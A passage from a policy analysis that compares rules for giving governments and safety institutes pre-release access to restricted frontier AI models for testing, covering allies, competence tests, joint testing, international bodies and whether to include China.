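| Developer's country first | Limited to one government's skills | Lowest | Fast for that country, slow for others | Poor |
| Allies next | Better, if the allies are skilled | Low for a small group | Fast if agreed in advance | Poor for non-allies |
| Proven competence and security | Best for each body added | Low | Slow to set up, then fast | Reasonable, but favours rich countries |
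| Exposure to harm | Good for local dangers | Varies widely | Slow, because countries will dispute it | Good in principle |
| Joint test teams | Good, if members use different methods | Low, with one shared system | Fast for an established team | Fair among members |
| International body | Potentially broad | Uncertain | Years to set up | Best, if members share control |
| Findings without the model | Adds no new tests | Low, but findings can be sensitive | Fast once a test is done | Wide reach, but requires trust |

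Giving the developer's country priority is the simplest rule and the closest to current American practice. Its main weakness is that other countries must rely on a government that may want to use the model itself. Chatham House cites reports that Anthropic engineers help the NSA use Mythos in operations against foreign adversaries. A foreign government would therefore have good reason to want a second opinion if the NSA called a model safe to share.

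Adding allies would improve detection at little extra risk, but someone would have to decide which countries count as allies. Chatham House reports attempts to negotiate a "trusted partners" scheme for cutting-edge AI at the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies and the EU. It expects such a scheme to increase fears of a gap between countries with access and those without. Alliances also change faster than institutes can build skills. Between June and October, AISI lost access, regained it, missed a major model and was promised access to the next ones, while its competence presumably hardly changed.

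Under a rule based on competence and security, institutes could take regular proficiency tests, as chemical weapons laboratories do, and pass a security inspection. The main attraction is that an institute that passed could keep its access through a diplomatic quarrel. But skill can't be the only test. The chemical weapons system approves laboratories in China, Iran and Russia, and no American developer would give those laboratories a version of Mythos without safeguards. Some political judgement about trust would remain, as it did in the nationality rules for nuclear inspectors, but a published rule would at least separate that judgement from the assessment of skill.

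Allocating access by exposure to harm would favour the countries with the most to lose. In late November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that there was evidence AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Britain also has a capable safety institute, but many exposed countries don't. A poor country with old hospital computers may be at greater risk and have nobody who can test a model.

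Most exposed countries need repairs and warnings more than a chance to investigate the model. Some could also use the model to find their own weak points. Narayan said that frontier AI had found more than 1,000 possible weak points in two British pilot projects. A developer can support this work through supervised access, with safeguards suited to the job, without handing over a version built for evaluators. Exposure justifies help with defence more than a place on the test team, unless the country knows something the testers don't, such as how local criminals work or whether safeguards hold in its language.

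The American and British institutes have already tested models jointly. In late 2024 they tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and in 2026 they examined Kimi K3. A joint team can share one secure system and one set of logins, which should make a leak less likely than two separate tests would. But if its members agree on every method beforehand, they may all miss the same problems, so each institute should be free to run some tests that the others haven't seen.

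Sharing findings without the model is the easiest way to include many countries. A summary of which defences failed would help a government that has no testers, and it could arrive within days of the test. Exact exploits would have to go first to the people who can repair the software. But recipients must trust whoever ran the test, and they can't ask follow-up questions. They also depend on the tester to publish, and the White House reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports. During such a pause, countries that had given up a claim to the model in exchange for findings might get neither the model nor the findings.

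### International proposals

Governments launched a network of safety institutes in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU and Kenya. Members have compared methods and run joint tests, but membership gives them no right to access a company's unreleased model. AISI was a member when it missed out on access to Mythos 5.1. The network could still make access easier, for instance by agreeing on one security inspection that every developer would accept.

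The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which France announced on 9 November, does little more for access. The Next Web reported at the time that six countries and ten companies had signed it, including Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. A company can decide that testing by a foreign institute is not appropriate and still keep its promise. The alerts may prove more useful, because they could give governments some findings even without access to the model.

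Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). That oversight could become an international testing body. Burnham has also called for a deal in 2027 among the G20 group of large economies, which includes the United States and China.

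An international body could test models on behalf of countries that have no institute. Its own staff would do the testing, so no single government could withhold the results from it. But it would need the consent of the countries where developers are based, much as nuclear inspectors need the consent of the countries they visit. It would also take years to set up if it followed the example of the IAEA, which President Eisenhower proposed in December 1953 and which was founded in July 1957. If a testing body took as long after Guterres's call, it would open in mid-2030, and by then every restricted model of 2026 would probably be obsolete.

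A smaller version could start sooner, with a few approved institutes running tests under common rules and sending their findings to all participating governments. This would not require a new inspectorate or copies of any weights. The developers' home countries would still have to agree, and the US government has so far preferred deals with individual partners.

### Whether to include China

China is the hardest case for all these rules. It has skilled researchers, a large population exposed to AI's dangers and the leading developers of open-weight models, but it is also the country to which the US government most wants to deny access to American models.

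The United States has good reasons for caution, including the distillation that US agencies allege and China denies. A Chinese institute would also answer to the same government as the country's military hackers, and would have trouble refusing a request from them. If the third tester in the illustrative calculation were a Chinese body that was as good at finding flaws as the others but had a 25% chance of leaking, it would raise the chance of detecting a flaw by 14.7 percentage points and the chance of a leak by 24 points.

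One argument for including China is that excluding it from the newest model protects only a short lead, if AISI's estimate of a four- to seven-month lag in hacking ability is right. Another is that the United States and China share some dangers. A pathogen made with either country's model could kill people in both, and each government would want to know if the other had found a model that made such a pathogen easier to produce.

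China also has something to trade for access, unlike most countries without frontier developers. American and British testers need no permission to examine Kimi K3, but Chinese testers have no similar access to Mythos. If China followed the American example and made its companies submit new models to Beijing first, or stopped them from publishing weights, Western institutes would lose access that they now have without giving anything in return. Indonesia had similar leverage when it withheld its influenza samples.

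The two governments could start without giving each other access to their best models, by exchanging safety test methods, reports of serious incidents and warnings about dangers common to many models. They could then each test a model that the other's open-weight developers had already matched, using remote access and a fixed list of questions. A leak of the results would do little harm, and each side would learn whether the other kept to the terms. Even this has risks, because an evaluation method can show a rival which abilities to develop, and a warning about one model's weakness may also apply to its successor.

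The obstacles are also political. Chatham House sees promising signs of future talks between the United States and China, but thinks competition between them makes it hard for them to agree on safety. A hotline for incidents would require less trust than a joint test and would be useful the first time a model from one country did serious damage in the other.
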